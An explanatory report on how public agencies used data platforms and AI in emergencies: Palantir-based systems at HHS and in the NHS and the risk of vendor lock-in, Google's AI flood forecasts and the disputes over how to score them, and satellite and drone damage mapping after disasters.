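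*HHS Did Not Ensure Foundational Cybersecurity Controls Were in Place*, an audit by the department's inspector general, found that HHS had launched the platform without completing a risk assessment, a privacy assessment, a security plan or a contingency plan. HHS had also used hospital data from the TeleTracking portal without completing the required security review of the contractor's cloud service. The audit did not concern an actual breach. The inspector general withdrew the first version of the report and revised the finding about the portal after further work. The office later closed its three remaining recommendations, two because HHS had moved HHS Protect to the CDC and one because HHS had written minimum security rules for systems launched in an emergency.

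HHS Protect also failed to end the fragmentation that had justified it. In 2024 GAO counted 99 HHS systems that supported pandemic preparedness and response. HHS had no complete list, so GAO had to compile one with the department's agencies. Two systems run by the same office collected similar data on cases, deaths and hospital admissions. HHS told GAO that in November 2024 it had shut down HHS Protect and merged it into DCIPHER, the CDC system whose limits had led to HHS Protect's creation. By December 2025 HHS had supplied no evidence of the merger.

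### Tiberius and the vaccines

Tiberius was another American platform built on Palantir's software. Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines, used it from late 2020 to plan deliveries. Federal officials divided the available doses among the states in proportion to their adult populations. State officials could see their allocation in Tiberius and plan which hospitals, clinics and pharmacies should receive doses. They could then order the doses through an older CDC system.

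Dividing the doses among states needed no AI, since each state received them roughly in proportion to its adult population. Tiberius provided a common set of figures for planning. In December 2020, several states learned that their next shipments would be smaller than those figures had indicated. Gustave Perna, the general in charge of logistics, apologised and took responsibility for forecasts that had included doses not yet ready for release. A shared platform can pass a human planning error like this one to many states at once.

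Americans were vaccinated quickly in early 2021, but the speed also depended on manufacturers, pharmacies and state health departments. There seems to be no public evaluation comparing Tiberius with allocation through the CDC's existing systems, so its own effect on speed, waste or fairness is unknown.

### From the COVID-19 Data Store to a permanent NHS platform

In March 2020 the National Health Service (NHS) in England set up the COVID-19 Data Store, which brought together data including figures on hospital beds, ventilators and staff absence. Palantir supplied software for a nominal £1, and a two-year contract worth about £23 million followed in December. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think-tank, told the Health and Social Care Committee that the NHS got a better national picture of its data during the pandemic than had been possible before. Her comment supports joining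 data, but doesn't show which decisions improved.

In November 2023, this time after a competition, NHS England, which runs the service, awarded a consortium led by Palantir a contract worth up to £330 million for a permanent platform, the Federated Data Platform. According to *What’s happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), the contract has an initial term of three years from March 2024, with options to extend it to seven. Each hospital trust and regional planning board controls its own version of the software, which lets it view its existing datasets together without copying everything into one central database. NHS England runs a separate national version.

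The government defends the platform largely by citing its uptake and reported benefits. In an April 2026 answer, in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026), the minister, Preet Kaur Gill, said the programme was well ahead of its benefits forecast and had a "Green" rating from the government's project authority. Gill also said the platform had helped 100,000 patients undergo procedures. NHS England told the committee that 117 of 134 acute hospital trusts were using the platform by the end of March 2026, against a contractual target of 100.

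Scobie objected that nobody knows what would have happened without the platform. Hospitals were adopting other digital tools at the same time, and some would have improved anyway. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for NHS Greater Manchester, said that the length of a waiting list can be a misleading measure. Better data can quickly shorten a list by identifying people who have died or already been treated, which is useful but doesn't necessarily mean anyone still on the list is treated sooner. He also said that organisations that had relied on spreadsheets were benefiting from the platform, but that his own board already had technology that could match it.

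Most of these benefits concern routine care, but one claim is more relevant to a catastrophe. Ayub Bhayat, NHS England's director of data, said that the NHS could set up vaccination programmes on the platform in a matter of weeks and had recently started work there on one for meningitis B. In 2020 both countries had to assemble their platforms after the emergency began, so having one ready could save time early in an emergency, when it matters most. Bhayat did not say how long the same job would take on other software.

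Critics also worry about Palantir's military work and its access to patient data. NHS England's privacy assessment had listed only NHS staff as having a certain kind of access, but other authorised users and support staff had it too. Martin Wrigley, an MP, said that Palantir engineers had administrator access to a system handling identifiable data. Gill replied that only the description had been wrong, and that all access was audited, limited in time and restricted to legitimate purposes. Even if she is right, distrust could lead patients to withhold their data, which would make the platform less useful in an outbreak if many people were missing from it.

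Two parliamentary committees wanted the contract to end when its first term expired in March 2027. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called for an in-house replacement or a British supplier in *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026). The Health and Social Care Committee asked for an alternative in a letter reported in the Morning Star's *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir*.

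The UK government chose to extend Palantir's NHS contract. A review had concluded that replacing Palantir within four months would be too disruptive, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). In November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that the contract would run until 2029 and called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir’s NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now*). The tender for its successor will open in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. Doctors’ Association UK's *Palantir* (2026) gives the end date as March 2029 and says campaigners have jointly called for an exit plan now.

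The timetable supports that call. A tender that opens in July 2027 would finish in January 2029, about two months before the contract ends, and one that opens in October would finish after it. Rob Thompson, the chief technology officer for the health department and NHS England, told the committee that such transitions take one to three years. Some of that work can overlap with the tender, but he said nobody can know the technical path until a bidder has won. An independent evaluation led by Imperial College London is due to deliver its final report in 2029, probably too late to influence much of the tender.

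### How lock-in arises

The cost of switching can lock in a customer even when its contract lets it leave. Suppose a rival platform would be worth £10 million a year more to the NHS, and moving to it would cost £40 million. The move pays only if the NHS expects to use the new platform for more than four years. Each tool that staff build on the old platform raises the cost of moving.

Emergency purchases often start a government's reliance on one supplier. After HHS chose Palantir, which the CDC already used, the National Institutes of Health gave the company another uncompeted contract, worth up to $36 million for one year, to expand a database of COVID-19 records for researchers. The official reason, quoted in the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *NIH expands enclave for COVID-19 data with $36M Palantir contract*, was that no other source could meet the requirement. If so, the existing work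 on Palantir's software would have been part of the reason.

Data models also make it hard to switch suppliers. The NHS owns the platform's standard data definitions, which should make the data easier to move, but the workflows built on top are harder to move. Hennessy compared the platform to a bank vault whose customers can take their belongings elsewhere but have to leave the bank's tools behind. Shadbolt advised the NHS to obtain a warranty that its data model contains none of the supplier's intellectual property.

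Skills matter too, and Hennessy said the NHS had lost data specialists to redundancy and relied too much on its suppliers' staff. Leaving would also set back progress, because the NHS would have to stop developing the old platform while the new one caught up. That setback would be much more harmful during a catastrophe. When HHS changed how hospitals reported in the middle of the pandemic, the data were unreliable for months.

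Hennessy agreed that organisations that had very little before are most at risk of lock-in. They also seem to gain the most from the platform, so the hopes and the worries about AI and state capacity may both be justified for the same hospital.

A supplier can also gain undue influence over the officials who are supposed to supervise it, which is usually called capture. At the hearing, the MP Ben Coleman cited *Financial Times* reports of links between senior health officials and companies connected with the contract. Gill said that, as she understood it, none of those officials had taken part in awarding the contract. Such links do not prove capture. However, a health service with few specialists of its own is less able to notice self-serving advice from a supplier.

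NHS England and Palantir both say the contract has safeguards against lock-in. Bhayat told MPs that the NHS owns the intellectual property and can transfer it to a new supplier. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025) adds that Palantir must help plan a new tender and the move to another system. Gill pointed out that the government had already stopped using Palantir's software for the Homes for Ukraine refugee scheme. The government has also agreed to write a strategy to end lock-in, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). These protections are real, but nobody has tested them on a system this large. The review's conclusion about the four months suggests that a right to leave does little good when no replacement is ready.

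### What would count as evidence

The simplest good test would be to give hospitals a platform in random order and compare those that have it with those still waiting. If the average time to fill a shortage fell from ten days to six in the first group and from ten to eight in the second, the platform's effect would be two days, not four. Without random order, well-run hospitals might join first and make the software look better than it is.

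An emergency platform should be judged by outcomes such as the hours from shortage to delivery or the number of doses wasted. HHS would have needed a record of the shortages its teams missed, as well as the 2,600 they flagged. It could also have sent inspectors to count beds at a random sample of hospitals and compared their counts with the federal and state figures to find out whose data were wrong.

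A government can hold exercises in which some teams use the platform and others use their ordinary tools, which is easier than running a randomised trial during a catastrophe. The NHS could also move one region's data and workflows to another supplier before 2029, as a trial to find out how much leaving Palantir would cost.

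## Can AI flood forecasts protect people in states with weak warning systems?

Only a few per cent of the world's river basins have gauges to measure flow, and richer countries tend to have far longer public records. Google forecasts floods on rivers with and without gauges and publishes the results free on its Flood Hub website. Its river forecasts cover more than 2 billion people in 150 countries, according to *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026). This is a real gain in capacity for a government with no forecasts of its own. However, the forecasts miss many large floods, and a correct forecast helps only if somebody can act on it.

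### Forecasting a river that nobody measures

A catchment is the area that drains to a given point on a river. Fifty millimetres of rain can cause a flood in a steep catchment with wet soil but barely raise the river in a flat, forested one. Conventional models use equations for how water moves through soil, snow and channels. Hydrologists can't measure some of the quantities in these equations, such as how fast the soil drains, across a whole catchment, so they adjust the values until the model reproduces a long record of the river's flow. Rivers without gauges have no such record. For these rivers, the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), the European Union's worldwide forecasting service, uses values from gauged catchments that are nearby or have a similar climate (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, *AIFL*, 2026).

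Google's researchers instead trained a single model on data from 5,680 gauges. They gave it daily weather for each catchment, along with fixed features such as area, slope, soil and land cover. Because the model had to fit every gauge, it had to use these features to predict different flows from similar rain. To forecast a river without a gauge, the researchers enter its catchment's features and weather.

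The model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward. It works through a year of daily weather and updates many memory values each day:

new memory = *f* × old memory + *i* × new information

Both *f* and *i* lie between 0 and 1, and the network recalculates them daily. If *f* stays at 0.9, about 35 per cent of a stored value remains after ten days, compared with 90 per cent if *f* stays at 0.99. This lets some values fade quickly, like moisture in drying soil, and others last for months, like winter snow. In the first version, a second LSTM then processed seven days of weather forecasts and produced a range of likely flows for each day.

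### How Google tested the model

Google's researchers published their main test in 2024, with co-authors from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the intergovernmental organisation that runs GloFAS's forecasts. They divided the gauges into ten groups, trained the model on nine and predicted the tenth, then repeated this until they had predictions for every gauge. They also excluded the test years from training, so every score came from a gauge and a period that the model had not been trained on. GloFAS had an advantage in this test because its developers had calibrated it on some of the test gauges.

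The researchers defined floods by return period. A river reaches a five-year flood once in five years on average, so the chance in any one year is about 20 per cent. They calculated each threshold twice, once from the measured flows and once from the model's own simulated history. The model scored a hit if the measured and simulated flows crossed their respective thresholds within two days of each other. The overall score, F1, combines precision (the share of predicted floods that happened) with recall (the share of actual floods that the model predicted):

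F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Google's model had a higher F1 score than GloFAS at 70 per cent of gauges for two-year floods, 60 per cent for five-year floods and 49 per cent for ten-year floods. The two systems tied at many of the remaining gauges. Google's forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's estimates for the current day. The researchers could not compare the two systems' forecasts several days ahead because the archive of past GloFAS forecasts was incomplete.

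This was a clear improvement on GloFAS, but the scores were still low. For five-year floods, the model's average F1 ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific. If precision and recall are equal, a score of 0.21 means the model misses about four in five floods, and about four in five of its alarms are false.

### The dispute over what counts as a hit

In *When are AI models ready for deployment?* (2026), Li, Razavi and colleagues reassessed Google's flood model using its published code and predictions and reached a much harsher verdict. They objected to four choices in Google's evaluation as subjective: the separate thresholds for measured and simulated flows, the two-day window, the ten-year limit on return periods, and the use of GloFAS as the only benchmark.

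Requiring the predicted and actual floods to fall on the same day cut the model's median F1 for five-year floods from about 0.42 to under 0.20, even with Google's separate thresholds for predicted and measured flows. Li and colleagues pooled rarer floods from all gauges because only about 260 of the 5,065 gauges they examined had recorded a 100-year flood. The table compares Google's rules with stricter ones that apply the measured threshold to both flows and require a same-day match. All the figures are for estimates of the current day's flow, so real forecasts would do worse.

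| Return period | Floods missed, Google's rules | Alarms that were false, Google's rules | Floods missed, stricter rules | Alarms that were false, stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 66% | 68% | 94% | 93% |
| 50 years | 79% | 79% | 95% | 98% |
| 100 years | 86% | 83% | 94% | 99% |

Google's model still beat GloFAS under both ways of setting thresholds. Li and colleagues replied that beating a weak benchmark does not make a model useful, and that many countries have locally calibrated models that often outperform global ones. Those countries have good reason to keep their own models, but for a country without one, GloFAS is close to the right benchmark.

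Using separate flood thresholds for modelled and measured flows is reasonable for deciding when to issue a warning, but much less useful for telling a town how high the water will rise. Suppose a model always simulates 80 per cent of the true flow, and the measured ten-year threshold is 1,000 cubic metres per second. A flood of 1,050 would appear in the model as 840. That is a miss against the measured threshold, but a forecaster who knows that the model's own ten-year threshold is 800 would correctly issue a warning.

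Taccari and colleagues built a similar model, AIFL, for ECMWF and scored it both ways, requiring alarms and floods to match on the same day in both cases. With separate thresholds, AIFL detected 14 per cent of five-year floods, and 14 per cent of its alarms were false. With the measured threshold, it detected 35 per cent, but 63 per cent of its alarms were false. Under either method, it detected no floods with a return period of 20 years or more. Taccari and colleagues defend using separate thresholds to issue warnings but acknowledge that the low rate of false alarms is partly a product of the method. Their defence is not entirely independent, because two of them also co-wrote Google's 2024 test.

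Their case study shows how separate thresholds can mislead. During Storm Henk in January 2024, AIFL predicted the peak flow at one Belgian station almost exactly, a day ahead. The peak was roughly a five-year flood by the river's record, but at least a 20-year flood by the model's thresholds. An official who saw only the return period would have prepared for a much rarer flood than the one that arrived.

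Both time windows seem flawed. Li and colleagues are right that an estimate that places today's flood two days late is useless for evacuation. But the same-day rule counts a warning one day early as both a missed flood and a false alarm, even though people could have used it. A better test would accept slightly early warnings and reject late ones, with a narrower window for small rivers that rise in hours. The results for 100-year floods are uncertain whichever window is used, because the test covered only 38 years and the thresholds are extrapolations.

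Li and colleagues thank Google's team for comments on a draft but do not publish them. They respond to one argument, which they attribute to the team's framing, that aid programmes act at fairly low thresholds, so a model's ability to tell a 20-year flood from a 50-year one matters little. They point out that Zambia's early-action plan uses a 20-year threshold and that the size of a flood determines whom to evacuate first. Even if Google's rules are the right ones, the model missed two-thirds of ten-year floods, which makes it hard to call the model reliable for extreme events.

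### A newer model that gains most where gauges exist

Google has since replaced the model. According to Google Research's *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally*, the new model was trained on data from close to 16,000 gauges, up from 5,680, and also uses rainfall and temperature forecasts from GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model. It also copes better with missing data. A separate small network processes each weather source, and the model averages the available results, so it can still run if one source fails.

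Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, compared the two versions at about 1,220 gauges. They used the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which measures how closely predicted flow follows actual flow over the whole record:

NSE = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between actual flow and its average)

On the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), a perfect forecast scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. On rivers whose past records the model had trained on, the new version's forecasts six days ahead were statistically no worse than the old version's estimates for the current day. On rivers it had not trained on, the gain in lead time was only one day. Seven days ahead, the new version's median NSE was 0.64 on rivers it had trained on and 0.48 on the others, up from the old version's 0.37 on those other rivers. The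 upgrade therefore helped on rivers without gauges, but it helped much more on rivers with flow records.

Even the six-day gain may be overstated. Dai Yamazaki, a reviewer in the public discussion of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (2026), asked whether some test rivers were in the new model's training data but not in the old one's. If so, part of the improvement came from training on local records rather than from a better model.

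Several commentators in the same discussion noted that the paper gives no scores specifically for floods. It therefore does not resolve the dispute with Li and colleagues. The omission matters because GraphCast improved the timing of predicted flows but reduced their variability. Such AI weather models are usually trained to minimise squared error, which favours smooth forecasts over sharp extremes. This smoothing could lead the flood model to underestimate peaks several days ahead, when the added lead time should be most useful.

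### Learning about flash floods from the news

River gauges are little help with flash floods, which usually follow within six hours of heavy rain and often happen far from any gauge. Flash floods cause about 85 per cent of flood deaths, according to a World Meteorological Organization estimate cited by Zlydenko and Cohen. In March 2026 Google began forecasting flash floods in urban areas up to 24 hours ahead.

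Google first needed a record of past flash floods to train the model. Its Groundsource method uses Gemini, a large language model, to extract the place and time of each flood from news reports. The resulting dataset has 2.6 million events since 2000. In manual checks, 60 per cent of events had exactly the right place and time and 82 per cent were accurate enough for practical use, according to heise online's *Groundsource*. Google then trained an LSTM, a type of neural network, to predict from global weather data and local features whether a flash flood would occur in a given 20-by-20-kilometre square. An alert therefore covers 400 square kilometres, which is too large an area to predict whether a particular street will flood.

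To compare Google's model with an established warning system, Zlydenko and Cohen converted the US National Weather Service's flash flood warnings to the same squares and 24-hour periods. The American warnings had a recall of 22 per cent and a precision of 44 per cent, and Google's model had similar results in many of the countries that flood most often. The comparison is rough, because the American service designs its warnings for smaller areas and shorter periods. Precision is probably higher than reported for both, since some floods never reach the news and correct warnings of them are counted as false alarms.

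Groundsource depends on news coverage, just as river models depend on gauges, so it has more data for cities and for recent years, when more news was online. Google measured recall against a separate international disaster database and left out countries with fewer than ten recorded events, which excluded many African countries. As a result, nobody can yet check the forecasts in some of the places with the weakest warning systems.

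### Who acts on a warning?

Google publishes its flood forecasts on Flood Hub and offers email alerts, but it cannot order an evacuation or open a school as a shelter. National services and local authorities have to decide whether to trust the forecast, and someone then has to warn people who may not have smartphones. Those people also need a safe place to go and a way to get there.

Mali's Red Cross has a flood plan that is triggered without AI. It acts when upstream water levels, measured by the national hydraulics agency, pass a set threshold, and it estimates how long the flood will take to travel downstream. This leaves at most about four days to act. In September 2022 the plan went into effect in the village of Kaka, where it relied on Red Cross volunteers, government technical staff and the community, according to Anticipation Hub's *Flood early action protocol trigger report Mali*.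 Anticipation Hub's *Saving lives and reducing damage through anticipatory action in Mali* reports that the operation reached around 3,045 people in Kaka and nearby, but that figure does not show how much they would have lost without help.

AI could give the volunteers more time. *Assessing the riverine flood forecast skill of GloFAS and Google Flood Hub* (Kuipers, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested both systems on past floods in Mali's Niger and Senegal basins, comparing their forecasts with river measurements and with damage records from aid agencies, government and newspapers. The results suggested that either system could extend the warning beyond four days in areas that flood often. The two had similar skill in Mali, although Google's model had outperformed GloFAS worldwide. Poor records of past damage limited the test.

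Longer notice usually means more false alarms, and whether that is acceptable depends on what people do with the warning. If protecting a household costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L* in a real flood, acting on every alarm pays on average only when

precision > *C* / *L*

Google's rules give a precision of 32 per cent for ten-year floods, so an action taken on a warning has to prevent a loss of at least about three times its cost to be worthwhile. The stricter rules give 7 per cent, which raises the requirement to about 14 times the cost. Checking boats and moving medicines upstairs might be worthwhile even at 7 per cent, but evacuating a city probably would not.

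Some programmes in Nigeria provide help before floodwater arrives. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, runs one in Adamawa state, and the charity GiveDirectly has made payments in Kogi state. Cash suits uncertain forecasts fairly well, because a poor family can use the money even if no flood comes. But a false alarm leaves the programme with less money for the next flood. Better forecasts also don't ensure that families are enrolled in advance, able to collect the money and near a working market, all of which they need for the cash to help.

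Accuracy scores do not show whether people received a warning, moved to safety or suffered smaller losses. Zlydenko and Cohen cite an estimate that 12 hours' notice can reduce flash flood damage by 60 per cent, but it applies to early warnings in general and is not a measured effect of Flood Hub. A randomised trial could measure Flood Hub's effect, for instance by giving some communities a volunteer who passes on its forecasts.

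AI can help an experienced public agency forecast cyclones. During the 2025 Atlantic season, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center consulted an experimental Google DeepMind model, which they could check against established models, aircraft measurements and their own experience. They warned days ahead that Hurricane Melissa would become extremely powerful, and on 28 October it struck Jamaica as a category 5 storm, the highest category. Jamaica's government still had to organise evacuations and shelters. Deciding whether to act on an automated flood alert is much harder for a country with no hydrologists to assess it.

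### Depending on a free foreign service

Google has no legal duty to keep Flood Hub running, and a ministry that pays nothing has little influence over what the service covers. The ministry could easily switch to another forecast if one were available, so it does not face the vendor lock-in that the NHS faces with Palantir. The greater danger is that a finance ministry sees a free forecast as a reason to stop paying for gauges and hydrologists. The country would then lose the records that improve the forecasts and the people who can tell when they are wrong.

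In June 2026 Google released the code for both versions of its river model, including the training software, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Nearing and Cohen (2026), in *The next chapter in flood resilience*, report that national services can add their own river records and keep control of them. The Czech Hydrometeorological Institute tested the model and found it comparable to conventional models calibrated for local rivers. The institute also wrote software to connect the model to Delft-FEWS, a widely used forecasting platform. Computing power should not be a major obstacle, since the 2024 model took about ten hours to train on a single graphics processor.

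The released code would let a country keep using the model if it lost access to Flood Hub, but would replace only part of the service. A reviewer in the public discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper pointed out that an operational flood system also has to check incoming data, map which land will flood and distribute alerts. The released code mainly predicts river flow, and according to its configuration file, it differs from the version Google runs. A national service would have to supply the rest. The Czech institute has the staff to do that, but many of the countries that depend most on Flood Hub do not.

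The model also needs daily weather data from ECMWF, NASA and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, so cuts to public weather services could weaken a forecast that a country believes it controls. Because the new model can work with some inputs missing, losing one source should make its forecasts less accurate but not stop them.

Public alternatives make dependence on Google less worrying. GloFAS is one, and AIFL may become another, since ECMWF designed it for operational use. At 1,218 gauges shared by both models, AIFL had a median score of 0.636 on a measure similar to NSE, against 0.678 for Google's model, but AIFL did better at 43 per cent of the gauges. To address a form of distribution shift, its developers trained the model first on 40 years of reconstructed past weather and then on actual weather forecasts, which contain different errors. The second stage slightly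 lowered the median score but raised the average from 0.21 to 0.44, mainly by correcting very poor results on some rivers.

GloFAS, AIFL and Google's model all use ECMWF's weather forecasts, so an error in those forecasts could affect all three at once. Before Storm Henk, the AIFL forecast issued on 27 December missed the flood because the weather forecast it used predicted too little rain. A ministry that checks Google's Flood Hub against GloFAS may therefore find that the two agree even though both are wrong. An upstream gauge would show the river rising even if the weather forecast had missed the rain.

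## Does automated damage mapping speed up disaster relief?

After a disaster, officials need to know which streets have the worst damage before they can decide where to send rescue teams, shelter and inspectors. AI can turn a satellite image of a city into a map of damaged buildings within hours. However, getting the image can take longer than analysing it, and there is little evidence that people get help sooner when officials use these maps.

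### From image to map

Analysts first need an image from after the disaster and, ideally, one from before it. They then locate each building, either with software that detects buildings in the images or with existing maps of building outlines, called footprints. A model then assigns damage classes. Many models classify every pixel and then combine the pixels inside each footprint into one result for the building. Finally, analysts deliver the results in a format that responders can use.

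At the main public mapping services, experts still do most damage mapping by eye. The European Union's Copernicus Emergency Management Service, for example, orders satellite images of the affected area and produces damage maps within a few hours. But this work is costly and hard to scale up when several disasters happen at once, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, a review by Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026).

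Most automated methods grew out of xBD, a dataset from 2019 with before-and-after satellite images of 19 disasters. It has more than 850,000 building outlines, and human annotators put the buildings into four classes: no damage, minor damage, major damage and destroyed. A competition called xView2 invited researchers to train models on these images and ranked the models by

score = 0.3 × F1 for finding buildings + 0.7 × F1 for classifying damage

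As in the flood tests, F1 combines precision and recall. The damage term is the harmonic mean of the F1 scores for the four classes, which is low if any of them is low. A model that scored 0.9 on three classes and 0.1 on the fourth would get 0.30, although its ordinary average would be 0.70. The organisers' baseline model scored 0.27 overall, while the best model that Cioppa and colleagues list scores 0.82.

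### Why a high score can mislead

The competition's test images came from ten disasters that were also in the training data, so a model could score well by learning what damage looked like in those places. A government facing a new earthquake has no labelled examples from it. Roofs, street layouts and camera angles differ from one disaster to the next, another case of distribution shift. Cioppa and colleagues describe this effect in tests on BRIGHT, a newer dataset that includes radar images. Models scored around 50 per cent on a measure of overlap between the predicted and true maps if their training data included the disaster they were tested on, and less than 40 per cent if it did not.

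According to the review, researchers also define the task in incompatible ways. Some classify pixels, some classify buildings, and some only classify whether a small piece of an image contains damage, so their scores are not comparable. The labels differ too. Copernicus analysts use a "possibly damaged" class, which reflects their uncertainty more than the building's condition, and the BRIGHT paper suggests counting such buildings as intact.

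Damage models can also rely on shortcuts, as the COVID-19 scan models did. Damaged buildings usually stand near other damaged buildings, so a model can score well by classifying a building from its surroundings. In *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested nine models by digitally moving buildings into new surroundings without changing the buildings' own pixels. In disasters other than floods, the models classified 73 to 87 per cent of intact buildings as damaged when placed in a damaged neighbourhood.

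All nine models also missed between a third and half of the damaged buildings that stood among intact ones. Such buildings make up only 10 per cent of the damaged buildings in xBD's non-flood disasters, so missing them barely affects the score. But they made up 43 per cent in the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes.

Even the human labels are uncertain, because annotators usually work from images alone. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared labels for 15,814 buildings in both drone and satellite images after three American hurricanes. The labels differed for at least 29 per cent of the buildings, and the satellite labels showed less damage overall. Drone images are much sharper, but without ground inspections the researchers could not tell which labels were right. Overhead images rarely show cracked walls and never show a ruined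 interior under an intact roof. Satellites also often photograph a city at an angle, which can make buildings appear offset from their footprints and make before-and-after images harder to compare.

### How many flagged buildings are really destroyed?

Suppose an earthquake destroys 500 of a city's 10,000 buildings, and a model identifies 80 per cent of the destroyed buildings but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,500.

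| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Not destroyed | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

Only 46 per cent of the buildings the model flags are destroyed. The model wrongly flags 5 per cent of the buildings that are not destroyed, and there are so many of these that the wrong flags outnumber the correct ones. In a district where half the buildings are destroyed, 94 per cent of the same model's flags would be correct.

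The map would still help inspectors a great deal, because nearly half of the buildings it flags are destroyed, compared with 1 in 20 buildings picked at random. But it would be a poor basis for demolishing a house or refusing a claim, since it wrongly flags 475 buildings and misses 100 destroyed ones.

The total is also misleading, because 875 flags suggest far more destruction than there was. Officials who know the model's error rates can correct for this:

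number destroyed = (flagged − *f* × total) / (*r* − *f*)

Here *r* is the share of destroyed buildings that the model finds, and *f* is the share of other buildings that it wrongly flags. In the example, the formula gives (875 − 500) / 0.75, or 500 destroyed buildings. If officials wrongly believed that *f* was 3 per cent, they would estimate about 750. They therefore need to check a sample of buildings in the city itself rather than rely on error rates from past disasters.

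Cioppa and colleagues point out another weakness of F1, which is that it depends on which class the researchers treat as the target. In this example, the same map has an F1 of 0.58 for destroyed buildings and 0.97 for the others.

### Training a new model for each disaster

HASTE, an open-source platform from Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab, addresses distribution shift by training a small model on each new disaster. In *HASTE* (2026), Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues describe two methods that don't need an image from before the event. In the first, an analyst outlines examples of damaged buildings, intact buildings and background on the new image. HASTE trains a model on them, runs it over the whole scene and calculates what share of each building's footprint looks damaged. One round takes an hour or two.

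The second method uses a vision model, already trained on other images, to convert each building's appearance into a list of numbers. The analyst labels a few buildings, and a simple statistical model, logistic regression, uses those labels and the numbers to score all the other buildings within seconds. The analyst can then correct mistakes and run the statistical model again.

Robinson and colleagues tested the second method on xBD. The scores below show how well each model separated damaged buildings from intact ones (0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect).

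| Share of training labels used | HASTE with the best vision model | HASTE with its default vision model | Conventional neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 5% | 0.89 | 0.76 | not tested |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.80 | not tested |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.84 | not tested |
| 100% | not tested | not tested | 0.88 |

One per cent of the buildings in a disaster is only a few dozen, so one analyst could get a useful map fairly quickly. The default option runs quickly and needs little computing power, but its results are clearly worse, so an agency with enough computing power should probably change it. In practice, images tend to line up with building footprints less well than those in the xBD dataset do.

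HASTE and its predecessors have supported 31 disaster responses since early 2023. After the August 2023 wildfire in Lahaina, Hawaii, satellite images became available at 9 am and the lab delivered its map by 1 pm. For a tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, the map had a precision of 86 per cent and a recall of 80 per cent when the lab compared it with observations on the ground. For most other responses, the lab compared its maps with an analyst's reading of the same images. This check can't reveal damage the images don't show.

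Cloud often obstructs damage mapping. After Hurricane Melissa, it hid 65,000 of the 110,000 building footprints in the satellite images of Black River, Jamaica, and HASTE could only mark them as unknown. Radar works through cloud and at night, but its images are noisier and harder to interpret.

An outside evaluation of an earlier map was less favourable. Microsoft's *Turkey Earthquake Report* (2023) estimated damage in four cities for the national disaster agency, using images from the first three days. Researchers at CrisisReady (2025), a disaster-data group, later checked the map against the known condition of health facilities. According to Robinson and colleagues, the map correctly left 94 per cent of the undamaged facilities unflagged but found only 43 per cent of the damaged ones, partly because the software ignored rubble outside a building's footprint. Judging whole areas instead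 of single buildings raised the share of damaged facilities found to 71 per cent but produced more false alarms. A map like this can help officials decide which district to visit first, but a clinic it leaves unflagged may still be damaged.

### What free satellites can show

Detailed commercial images are not always available, especially in large disasters. The EU's Copernicus satellites photograph the whole world more than once a week, and the images are free. But each pixel covers 10 metres by 10 metres, so a house may fill only a few pixels. In *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response*, Dietrich, Alfredsson and colleagues (2025) matched 10,315 pairs of xBD images with Copernicus optical and radar images of the same places, then trained models to separate damaged buildings from intact ones.

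The results depended heavily on the type of disaster. For the Santa Rosa wildfire in California, the damage score was 0.96 when the training data included other images from the same fire and 0.83 when they did not. For Hurricane Matthew, the scores were 0.62 and 0.39. The model found none of the damage from an earthquake in Mexico, where the damaged buildings were small and scattered across a dense city. The most complex model performed best on disasters represented in its training data, but a simpler model performed better than it did on new disasters.

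Dietrich and colleagues also mapped the 2025 Palisades fire in Los Angeles, and their map closely resembled the official damage map. They used images from 1 and 7 February, more than three weeks after the fire began, so they tested the method's accuracy but not its speed. Free images seem best suited to showing which districts have burned or flooded while responders wait for sharper ones.

### A day to send the images, 18 minutes to analyse them

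Drones produce much sharper images than satellites, but also more data than people at the scene can examine. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, report that drone teams at recent American disasters delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of images a day. They built a model to assess building damage from these images, using 21,716 labelled buildings from ten disasters. They trained it on six of the disasters and tested it on the other four, where its average F1 across five classes was 0.55, compared with 0.18 for random guessing.

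Florida used the automated damage-mapping system after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. The model assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes of computing time. But the researchers waited about a day for the images in every case, mostly because of poor connections in the field (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning*). Even an instantaneous model would have shortened the total time, including the wait for images, by little more than 1 per cent.

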